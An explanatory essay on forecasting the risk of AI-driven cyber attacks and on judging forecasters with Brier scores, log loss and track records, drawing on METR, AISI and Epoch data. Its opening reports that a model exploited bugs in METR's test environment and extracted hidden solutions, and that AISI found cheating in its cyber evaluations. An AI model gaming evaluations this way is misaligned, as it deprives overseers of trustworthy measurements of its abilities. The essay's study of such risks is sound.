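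Cheating by models makes the problem worse. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in METR's test environment and extracted hidden solutions. METR estimated its time horizon at 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how those runs were treated, and trusted neither number, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

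The token cap biases results downwards. AISI estimates that AI needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week, so a fixed cap stops the longest tasks first. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifts the frontier time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14, though the higher figure is partly extrapolated because AISI's longest task is 12 hours. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex 10 million tokens instead of 2 million, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

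The cap also affects the doubling time. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models with much larger token budgets on seven benchmarks and found that newer models usually made better use of them. As a result, the trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the capped doubling time were still 4.7 months, the steeper trend would shorten it to about three months. That figure is a rough conversion, not a measurement, because AISI had published no newer doubling time on its blog by late October 2026.

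The right budget depends on the forecast. A low cap makes old and new models comparable and shows what AI can do cheaply. But an attacker can exceed that cap at modest cost. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 at about $85. The larger budget is therefore more realistic for a forecast about what criminals could do.

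Trends also break. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* attributes the fast growth since 2024 to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, and expects a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. By then this training would take up a sizable share of computing budgets, so it would have less room to keep growing faster than the budgets do. The argument is plausible, but the April models were above the trend.

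Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a different reason for caution. Data from inside OpenAI suggest that the length of real research tasks its AI can complete grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This slower growth matters more for running a long operation against people who fight back than for writing an exploit, where the AI can check at once whether the code works. AISI's results leave the ability to run such an operation largely untested, because its simulated networks have no active defenders.

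When either of two trends could hold, it is better to give each a probability than to forecast something in between, because a defence that is adequate against one outcome may fail against the other. In the example above, the halfway point after twelve months is a horizon of about 70 minutes, which neither trend predicts. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI progress, made in-between forecasts in early 2025, when it was unclear whether the faster growth since 2024 would last. It did last, and he admits in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that his forecasts were often too low.

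Todd also made a mistake with percentages. When ability grows exponentially, a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. He had been treating it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. AISI's simulated network attack shows how much this can matter. With 10 million tokens, the best model completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in August 2024 and 9.8 in February 2026. Adding the same number of steps every eighteen months would take AI to the end of the attack in 2030. Multiplying at the same rate would take it there in early 2027. Mythos Preview first got to the end in April 2026, though with a budget of up to 100 million tokens. (A score can't keep doubling once it passes 50%. Near the top, it makes more sense to ask how quickly the failures are halving.)

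### From ability to harm

Estimating the chance that anyone gets hurt takes a further step. One can return to the four claims about AI hacking, which have a deadline of 1 January 2028, and give each a probability, assuming the claims before it have come true. The figures here are illustrative.

- An AI that can take over three well-defended machines exists: 30%.
- If it exists, a model that anyone can download passes the same test: 50%.
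- If so, criminals or a state break into an organisation with a zero-day exploit that an AI wrote: 40%.
- If so, one such break-in costs at least $1 billion: 20%.

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.012, or 1.2%. This method, called a chain of conditional probabilities, is mainly useful for showing which number matters most to the answer. A reader who finds 1.2% too low has to say which of the four should be higher, and by how much.

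The second step is the easiest to estimate from data. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, because its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that training produces. Its safeguards are easy to remove, and the developer can't take it back. Several groups have measured how far such models trail the best closed ones at hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Lee and Barry (2026) put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. Lyptus had earlier found a lag of 5.7 months. AISI measured four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, comparable to a closed model from February.

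A lag can be converted into a probability once there is a deadline. Suppose the ability does appear in a laboratory between the start of December 2026 and 1 January 2028, and is equally likely to appear at any point in those thirteen months. If open-weight models follow six and a half months later, one will arrive before the deadline only if the ability appears in the first half of the period, which gives the 50% estimate. A four-month lag would give 69%, and a ten-month lag, the longest AISI found in 2025, would give 23%. With a lag of six and a half months, a model that arrived in time would leave attackers an average of only about three months before the deadline, so the later estimates of 40% for a break-in and 20% for a billion-dollar loss look high.

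The lag could also be longer for a sudden jump than for ordinary progress. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch's index of cyber ability in October, while Mythos Preview had scored 165 in April. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests. By this measure, no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview six months after its announcement, but Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the April jump.

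### How a chain can mislead

A chain leaves out some routes to harm, such as the attacks on unpatched systems that NCSC expected. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public in the browser's code but had not yet reached users.

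Suppose the ability in the first step never arrives, which has a 70% chance, and that even then there is a 3% chance of a billion-dollar attack through such recently fixed flaws. That adds 2.1 percentage points and brings the total to 3.3%, nearly three times the original answer. The fourth question would still resolve No, because it asks only about zero-days, but the harm would be the same. Other routes to that harm include theft of a closed model and ways around its safeguards. People who build a chain tend to describe one vivid story and forget the rest, so it helps to start from the harm and list every way it could happen before assigning any numbers.

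Another mistake is to multiply the overall chances of the steps. In this example, the chance that the first three steps all happen is 6%, and the chance of the billion-dollar break-in is 1.2%. Multiplying the four overall chances (30%, 15%, 6% and 1.2%) gives 0.003%, which is about 370 times lower than the correct 1.2%. Each figure already includes the difficulty of the steps before it, so multiplying them counts that difficulty repeatedly.

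A subtler version arises when the same cause affects every step. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, the four steps have chances of 50%, 70%, 60% and 35%. If it is slow, they have chances of 10%, 30%, 20% and 5%. The averages are 30%, 50%, 40% and 20%, as before, and multiplying them again gives 1.2%. But the chance of all four steps happening is 7.35% if progress is fast and 0.03% if it is slow, which averages to about 3.7%. Multiplying the averages gives too low a figure because the first step happening is evidence of fast progress, which raises the chance of the second step from 50% to 63%.

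Dependence can also lower the estimate. A widely publicised new ability may lead companies to repair their software, which makes serious harm less likely once the ability exists. Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview to encourage such repairs. It is hard to say which effect is stronger. Lambert saw little public evidence of harm more than a month after the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, and argued that even releasing the weights of Mythos Preview in April would have been more or less fine. He grew less confident after a surge of critical vulnerability disclosures that people named "Black October", though he largely stood by his view.

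A month without a disaster is weak evidence if one expects at most a few such disasters in a hundred years, and a single bad week is weak evidence too. In late October, hackers were suspected of stealing billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, a loss that would easily pass the $1 billion threshold. But as Lambert notes, the industry has a very long history of hacks. The right comparison for such a loss is the industry's past rate of large thefts, and an attack counts toward the fourth claim only if an AI wrote the exploit.

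### Estimating quantities instead of a single yes or no

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the expected yearly damage from nine kinds of attack, whereas a chain of probabilities gives the chance of one defined disaster. For each kind, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attacks each one launches in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage when it does. Because the four factors are multiplied, modest increases in each can produce a large increase in damage. For example, ten groups that each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $1 million of damage per success cause $10 million of damage a year. If AI raises those figures to 12 groups, 30 attempts, 8% and $1.5 million, the yearly damage rises to about $43 million.

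Murray and colleagues began with estimates of each factor in a world with little or no AI, then asked how each would change if AI reached given scores on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for one kind of attack, in two rounds with a discussion in between. To scale this up, the researchers also had language models play the part of experts. The experts and the models gave ranges, and a computer repeatedly drew a value from each range and combined the values to produce a spread of possible damage.

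AI of the time raised the expected damage in seven of the nine cases. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success, and they disagreed more when the benchmark task was harder. The simulated experts gave similar chances of success to the human experts, but often predicted much smaller effects on quantities. They were also more certain of their answers, particularly about very capable AI. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, but the simulated experts' narrow ranges are a reason for caution, because a narrow range can leave out much of the chance that a capability arrives early.

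Since then the inputs have started to become less useful, as Cybench is now almost saturated. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and hope that experts will use the numbers to find out where they disagree.

The simple chain can serve the same purpose. Suppose a forecaster gives the billion-dollar break-in a 10% chance, against the reader's 1.2%. Even if the first step were certain, the reader's estimate would rise only to 4%, so faster progress in the laboratory can't explain the gap by itself. The forecaster must also expect open-weight models to catch up sooner, attackers to act faster or the damage to be worse. The reader can check the assumption about open-weight models against the measured lag.

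## Scoring forecasters when the events are rare

If a reader's own estimate is 1.2% and a forecaster says 10%, the forecaster's past results may help the reader decide which estimate to trust. Grading them requires a scoring rule, a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a number.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. Some tournaments add the squared errors for "it happens" and "it doesn't", which doubles every score. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the US intelligence tournaments of 2011 to 2015 did this, so interpreting a published score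 requires knowing which version it uses.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With the sign reversed, so that lower is again better, it is called log loss. A forecast of 10% has a log loss of 0.105 if the event doesn't happen and 2.303 if it does. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens has an infinite loss.

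The Brier score and log loss are both proper, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) gives a short proof for the Brier score. If the true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from the event's unpredictability and is the same for every forecaster. The second is zero only when q equals p. The expected log loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is also lowest only when q equals p.

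Many natural-looking scoring rules do not encourage forecasters to report what they believe. Under a rule that uses the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, where lower scores are better, someone who believes an event has a 5% chance would expect a score of 0.095 by forecasting 5% and 0.05 by forecasting 0%. Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50% is no better for rare events, because it gives forecasts of 1%, 10% and 49% the same credit.

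### A forecast of 1% against a forecast of 10%

Suppose the true chance of a serious AI-driven attack is 5% on each of many questions. One forecaster always says 1% and another always says 10%. The table also includes a third forecaster who knows the true chance.

| Forecast | Brier, event | Brier, no event | Expected Brier | Log loss, event | Log loss, no event | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
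| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.0491 | 4.605 | 0.010 | 0.240 |
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 2.996 | 0.051 | 0.199 |
| 10% | 0.8100 | 0.0100 | 0.0500 | 2.303 | 0.105 | 0.215 |

The 5% forecaster scores best under both rules. The forecaster who says 1% comes second under the Brier score, narrowly ahead of the one who says 10%, but log loss reverses that order. The Brier score measures errors in percentage points, and 1% is four points from the true probability while 10% is five. Log loss is closer to measuring errors as ratios, and 1% is too low by a factor of five while 10% is too high by only a factor of two.

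The two rules disagree only when the true chance is between about 4% and 5.5%. Below that range both favour the 1% forecaster, and above it both favour the 10% forecaster. But Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that the Brier score ranks even a forecast of 0% above any forecast more than twice the true chance. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, gives the example of an event with a 10% chance, where a forecast of 0% beats one of 25%. Jewson calls the 0% forecast a disaster because it rules out something that happens one time in ten, and wants meteorologists to stop using the Brier score altogether.

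Which of two inaccurate forecasts is worse depends on what people will do with them. Everyone who might take a precaution has an action threshold, the probability above which the precaution is worth taking. Suppose the true chance of an event is 5%, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 10%. A hospital with a threshold of 2% should act, but it wouldn't if it trusted the 1% forecast. A hospital with a threshold of 7% should not act, but it would if it trusted the 10% forecast. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves that the Brier score averages the losses from such mistakes evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 100%, while log loss gives a threshold c the weight 1/(c(1 − c)). Under log loss, the hospital with the 2% threshold therefore counts more than three times as much as the one with the 7% threshold.

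Log loss is therefore usually the better rule for small chances of serious harm, where many precautions are a small burden compared with the harm and the thresholds for acting are low. Serafini and colleagues also tend to favor it for alarm systems in which overconfidence could lead to deaths. If all the users share one known threshold, it is better to use neither rule and instead add up the harm and the burden of precautions that would have resulted from following each forecaster.

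Log loss also has a weakness, because one disputed ruling can dominate a forecaster's score. A forecaster who gave a 0.1% chance to a fully automated attack before the Hugging Face incident would have a loss of 6.9 if the judges count the incident and 0.001 if they don't. If they count it, the forecaster would need about 250 non-events to catch up with a rival who said 1%.

Some organisers cap the penalty. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training AI forecasters, shows that with a cap, honest forecasts no longer always get the best expected score. If the score treats the probability given to the actual outcome as at least 0.1%, someone who believes an event has a 0.2% chance expects to score slightly better by saying 0%. Rounding forecasts below 0.1% up to 0.1% before scoring them is safer, because saying 0% then gains nothing.

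### How slowly the evidence comes in

The gap between two forecasters' total log losses also measures how strongly the evidence favours the better scorer. If the questions are independent, the gap is the logarithm of how many times more probable the full set of outcomes was under the better scorer's forecasts than under the other's.

Each non-event favours the forecaster who says 1% over the one who says 10% by a factor of 0.99/0.90 = 1.1. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 requires 32 non-events in a row (1.1^32 is about 21), which takes eight years at four questions a year. A single event favours the 10% forecaster by a factor of ten, which cancels about 24 non-events.

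Even then, the odds can favor the worse forecaster. If the true chance of each event is 5%, there is a 19% chance that none of the 32 events happens, which would give 20-to-1 evidence for the 1% forecaster, whose estimate was too low by a factor of five. After 120 questions, the 10% forecaster should be well ahead on log loss, but the 1% forecaster will still lead about 28% of the time.

The problem gets worse as the probabilities shrink. Serafini and colleagues compared forecasts of 0.1% and 0.033% over 10,000 chances for an earthquake. By their test, more than 12 earthquakes would favour the higher forecast, fewer than two would favour the lower one, and any number in between would be inconclusive. If the higher forecast were exactly right, there would be more than 12 earthquakes only about a fifth of the time.

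Luck matters a lot even when events are common. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) considers a forecaster who is always ten percentage points off on questions with a true chance of 50%. That forecaster still has a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true chances over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. MacKay's rule of thumb is that if two people's forecasts typically differ by ten points, their average Brier scores over 100 questions should differ by more than 0.02 before anyone calls one of them better. MacKay won the 2010 World Cup tournament at York University's mathematics department by 0.002, and attributes the win to luck.

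Large tournaments produce lucky winners. Aldous simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate one never won. The best forecasters gave nearly the same answers and so got nearly the same scores. Many others were moderately wrong, and a few of them beat the best because their errors happened to be in the direction that events took.

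The effect weakened when even the best contestants made sizeable errors. Aldous also assumed that contestants' errors were independent, though real people read the same news and tend to be wrong together. So a single tournament win is weak evidence of skill, and doing well again on new questions is much stronger evidence. Some forecasters in the US intelligence tournaments did so.

### Judging by disasters, or by quiet years

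People usually look up old forecasts after something has gone wrong. An earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy killed 309 people in 2009, and a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in 2012 for failing to warn the public. The scientists won their appeal. Estimates from the days before the earthquake put the chance of a strong one in the area at around one in a thousand. That may have been a good estimate, and we can find out by looking at all the other days and places that got the same figure.

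*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes how forecasters who always predict calamity look best if people examine forecasts only after disasters. An honest forecaster then has to choose between being accurate and looking good. For example, suppose 100 independent questions each have a 5% chance of ending in disaster, and five do. The table gives the average log loss of three forecasters who each give the same probability for every question.

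| Forecast on every question | The 5 disasters only | The 95 quiet cases only | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.105 | 2.303 | 2.193 |
| 5% | 2.996 | 0.051 | 0.199 |
| 0.1% | 6.908 | 0.001 | 0.346 |

The alarmist easily scores best when only the disasters are counted, but scores by far the worst across all cases. Using a proper scoring rule doesn't fix this, because selecting cases by their outcome makes any such rule improper.

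Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in real data when they compared four statistical models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. One model was best for both over the whole period, but a cruder model beat it when they kept only the most extreme tenth of quarters. On those quarters, inflation forecasts made a year ahead even seemed more accurate than forecasts for the current quarter, which makes no sense.

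The opposite mistake is to judge people only on quiet years. Whoever gave the lowest number then wins, even if that number was reckless. In the table, that is the person who said 0.1%. This is a danger with AI hacking, where most of the feared events have not happened and some may never happen. We can't tell from a record with no events whether a forecaster would have noticed one coming.

Years without an event still provide some evidence. Twenty-five years without a "cyber Pearl Harbor" favour a forecaster who gave it a 0.1% chance each year over one who gave it 4%, by odds of about 2.7 to 1. That is weak evidence for the sceptic, and a single such attack would far outweigh it.

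Scoring every case avoids both mistakes. It is also safe to group cases by the probability the forecaster gave, for example by collecting everything that got about 5% and counting how much of it happened. With 100 independent forecasts of 5%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see between two and nine events about 93% of the time, so this check can reveal only large errors.

Calibration alone can also favour the less useful of two forecasters. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others looks worse calibrated but is more useful, and does better on both the Brier score and log loss.

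### When many questions depend on one cause

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Suppose 32 questions ask whether an AI-written worm will reach each of 32 countries this year. If nobody releases such a worm, all 32 resolve No together, and the odds in favour of the 1% forecaster are close to 1.1 to 1 instead of 21 to 1. If one worm reaches every country, the 10% forecaster has been right about one event, not 32.

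By a standard approximation, n questions whose outcomes have an average correlation of r provide about as much information about the underlying rate as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent questions. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces 32 questions to the equivalent of about eight independent ones. Repeated forecasts on the same question add no outcomes. RAND's panel made 327 forecasts about state-backed AI attacks, but there was only one outcome to score them against.

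Correlation between questions also rewards gambling. Paleka and colleagues give the example of questions answered in 2024 about American politics in 2025. A careful forecaster would have averaged over both possible winners of the presidential election. One who assumed a particular winner would have had about an even chance of doing very well on the whole set, and so a better chance of ranking first.

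Many questions about AI depend on how fast AI progresses. Someone who assumed in early 2025 that progress would be fast could have been right about dozens of benchmarks by the end of 2026, mostly because of that one assumption. Getting it right matters, but it is little evidence that the same person can estimate how often attackers succeed. Scoring people over several separate periods helps, provided that they made their forecasts at different times and so could not carry one lucky assumption through the whole record.

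### The same questions on the same dates

A Brier score can't be interpreted without knowing which questions the forecaster answered. Someone who always gives the correct base rate b expects a score of b(1 − b), which is 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance and 0.25 for coin flips. A mediocre forecaster of rare events will therefore score far better than an excellent forecaster of close elections. People who choose their own questions can improve their scores by choosing easy ones.

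In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) tested seven AI models on the same 40 questions from the prediction site Manifold. Differences between questions explained 85% of the variation in Brier scores, while differences between models explained 0.5%. Seven models are too few to measure the differences between models well, but if two of them had been scored on different questions, the gap between their scores would mostly have reflected which questions each was given.

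Averaging scores across rare and common events can also hide skill at predicting the rare ones. Paleka and colleagues consider 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips gets an average Brier score of 0.125. One who gives every rare event a 5% chance but cuts the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 gets about 0.10 and looks better. Anyone worried about rare disasters would prefer the first forecaster, so rare events need to be scored separately.

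A fair comparison uses forecasts made on the same day as well as on the same question. On the RAND question, someone whose view of the risk never changed could have said 15% in December and 1% in mid-June, but the June forecast scores better because the question resolved No. The forecasting site Metaculus partly corrects for this with its peer score. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) defines this as the forecaster's log score minus the log score of the geometric mean of the other forecasters' predictions on the same question. A forecaster therefore gains more by beating the others on a hard question than by agreeing with them on an easy one.

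### How reputations grow

Most public forecasters are never scored, so their reputations depend on which predictions people remember. A commentator who makes 20 independent predictions, each with a 10% chance of coming true, has an 88% chance of getting at least one right. If the audience remembers only that one, the commentator seems unusually good at forecasting. After the 2008 financial crisis, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it, under headlines such as "He told us so". Lerch and colleagues cite research on a Wall Street Journal survey in which the forecasters who did best on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall.

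Vague wording lets a forecaster claim either outcome. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30%, but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success". After the invasion failed, the report's author said they had meant "not too good". If it had succeeded, the same words would have looked like good judgement. An analyst who wrote in 2025 that AI "could soon" cause a serious breach can likewise claim to have predicted the Hugging Face incident, and would have had nothing to retract if it had never happened.

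### Auditing a forecaster's record

Anyone with a spreadsheet can check a record in an afternoon, if the forecaster has left one.

1. Fix the subject and the period first, then collect every forecast the person made within them. Work from archives, not from the person's own list of successes.

2. Set aside claims with no clear event, date or probability, and note how many there are. If 40 of 50 claims are too vague to score, that is the main finding. Where a published scale gives a phrase a range, as British intelligence does for "unlikely", score both ends of the range.

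3. Look up how each question resolved. Keep the quiet ones, leave open questions unscored until their deadline, and mark any ruling that a reasonable person could dispute.

4. Group questions that depend on the same cause, and treat the number of groups as a rough guide to how much evidence there is.

5. Choose a rival who answered the same questions on the same dates. If there isn't one, use the base rate or a simple trend, worked out only from what people knew at the time.

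6. Calculate both average scores, with the rare events separate from the rest. Then remove the most influential outcome and see whether the winner changes. Suppose the forecasters who say 1% and 10% have answered 40 independent questions, and two events happened. The Brier score narrowly favours the 1% forecaster, and log loss favours the 10% forecaster by odds of 2.7 to 1. Without one of the two events, log loss favours the 1% forecaster by 3.7 to 1. A record like that cannot separate them.

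7. Convert the gap in total log loss into odds, reduce them to allow for the grouping in step 4, and change your trust in the forecaster by no more than that. With AI the change will often be small. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found that forecasters of human-level AI have too few resolved forecasts for anyone to measure their calibration. A reader who finds the same with a forecaster of AI hacking has to fall back on the forecaster's reasons, and can check those against measured trends and past rates.

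## What the track records on AI show

Hardly anyone has a long enough record of AI forecasts to audit in this way. But several groups have answered the same questions on the same dates, and enough of those questions have resolved to compare the groups' answers with each other and with what happened.

In mid-2021, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters to predict how AI would score on two hard benchmarks. Their forecasts were far too low, and Sarma and colleagues report that results on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, were among the scores the forecasters had thought very unlikely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, reports that forecasters underestimated progress again in Steinhardt's follow-up contest for 2023.

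Accounts differ on who did worst. Sarma and colleagues say the superforecasters from the forecasting company Hypermind did, because they kept underestimating progress in the second year, when machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. A few benchmarks could hardly have settled the question, but a larger tournament soon compared the two groups directly.

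### Superforecasters and experts on the same questions

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to a post the institute wrote with Hadshar, it designed the tournament's four stages of forecasting and debate to encourage persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side moved the other's views much in four months of discussion.

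By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of these were about AI performance on MATH, MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school pupils. AI did better on all four than either group had thought likely. The table gives the probabilities from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* and the ratio between them.

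| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65. If the questions were independent, someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now favour the experts on AI progress by 65 to 1.

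But the questions were not independent. All four results depended on how quickly language models would get better at reasoning, and two of the four were about mathematics. If they amount to a single question, the fairest figure for the odds is the geometric mean of the four ratios, about 2.8 to 1. Those odds would move someone who started with equal trust in both sides only to about 74% against 26%. An average correlation of 0.5, between full independence and a single question, would make the four questions worth about 1.6 independent ones and the odds about 5 to 1. Four outcomes are too few to measure the correlation, but it was surely high, so the lower odds are much closer to the truth.

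The experts were also only less wrong. Someone who knew nothing about AI and gave each of the four results a 50% chance would have beaten the experts by 31 to 1 on the same arithmetic. (That person would have done terribly on the tournament's other questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen.)

On climate technology, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. The AI results may therefore show that the experts understood AI better, or only that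 experts are optimistic about their own field and AI happened to progress quickly.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is well within what chance would produce. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public.

However, individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or continuing the trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

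The no-change rule did well overall because it scored well on most of the non-AI questions, but it would have missed all four AI results badly. Its overall result therefore doesn't justify assuming that nothing will change in AI. A forecaster's average over many subjects can hide a large error on the one a reader cares about.

### A survey of people who expected fast progress

Unlike most of the superforecasters of 2022, the people who answered AI Digest's survey for 2025 expected a lot from AI. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the group behind AI 2027, describes the 421 respondents as mostly junior. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. AI Digest found the respondents mainly through the social network X and its own newsletter,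 so they do not represent AI researchers in general.

They forecast scores on five benchmarks and several effects on the wider world for the end of 2025. Besides Cybench, the benchmarks were RE-Bench (seven machine-learning research problems, where a score of 1 matches a human expert), SWE-bench Verified (500 real programming problems), OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) and FrontierMath (very hard math problems whose answers a computer can check).

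| Question | Starting level | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

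The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Cybench, the only hacking benchmark, had the largest error of the five benchmarks. AI was failing 65% of Cybench tasks when the forecasters answered. They expected that share to fall to 38%, but it fell to 18%. Measured by how often the failure rate halves, progress was more than twice as fast as they forecast.

Epoch AI suggests two reasons for the miss, based on explanations from a few dozen respondents. First, many relied on a general impression that the benchmark was hard instead of extrapolating the existing trend. Second, many thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, because evidence that a model could hack would bring unwelcome scrutiny. Since the survey counted only reported scores, a respondent could have expected AI to reach 80% in the laboratory and still have forecast 60%. So part of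 the error may have come from misjudging what companies would publish rather than what AI could do, and anyone who used the 62% to plan defences would have been misled even if the respondents had understood the technology perfectly.

On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, respondents' forecasts were too high. They argued that AI companies train their models specifically to do well on it, and that scores usually rise fast once they reach the middle of the range. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly correct, even though they led to forecasts that were too high, and is puzzled that the score stopped at 81%. The remaining faults in the test don't explain this, because 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model.

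One surprising model can distort forecasts, as happened with the FrontierMath benchmark. In December 2024, within a month or so of the benchmark's release, OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. Forecasts made before o3 were about 30% too low, and those made afterwards were about 10% too high. The writer of Epoch AI's analysis had also expected more than 50% by the end of 2025. But AI scored 94% by September 2026, so these overestimates don't show that enthusiasts always overreact to a jump.

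Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models. They gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance of the same for a model's ability to act on its own, and a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three rose, which was mildly surprising, since the forecasts implied a 12% chance of this if the questions were independent. Respondents had doubted that AI could give much help to people with only basic training in biology, a mistake that biologists and superforecasters also made in a separate study. Because OpenAI judged the risk of its own models, respondents were partly forecasting what the company would admit.

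Respondents made their largest error on revenue, expecting the three companies' total to reach about half of what it did. Their starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but that explains only part of the gap. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold. The same respondents expected public concern about technology to rise more than fourfold, but it rose by less than half.

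About a third of the respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Across the seven questions in the table, about 77% of these ranges did, which is close to 80% but rests on only seven outcomes. The ranges were too narrow for Cybench, where 70% contained the answer, and for revenue, where 58% did. Progress was most surprising on these two questions, so people relying on the ranges would have been unprepared for the outcomes that mattered most.

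### Forecasts for 2026

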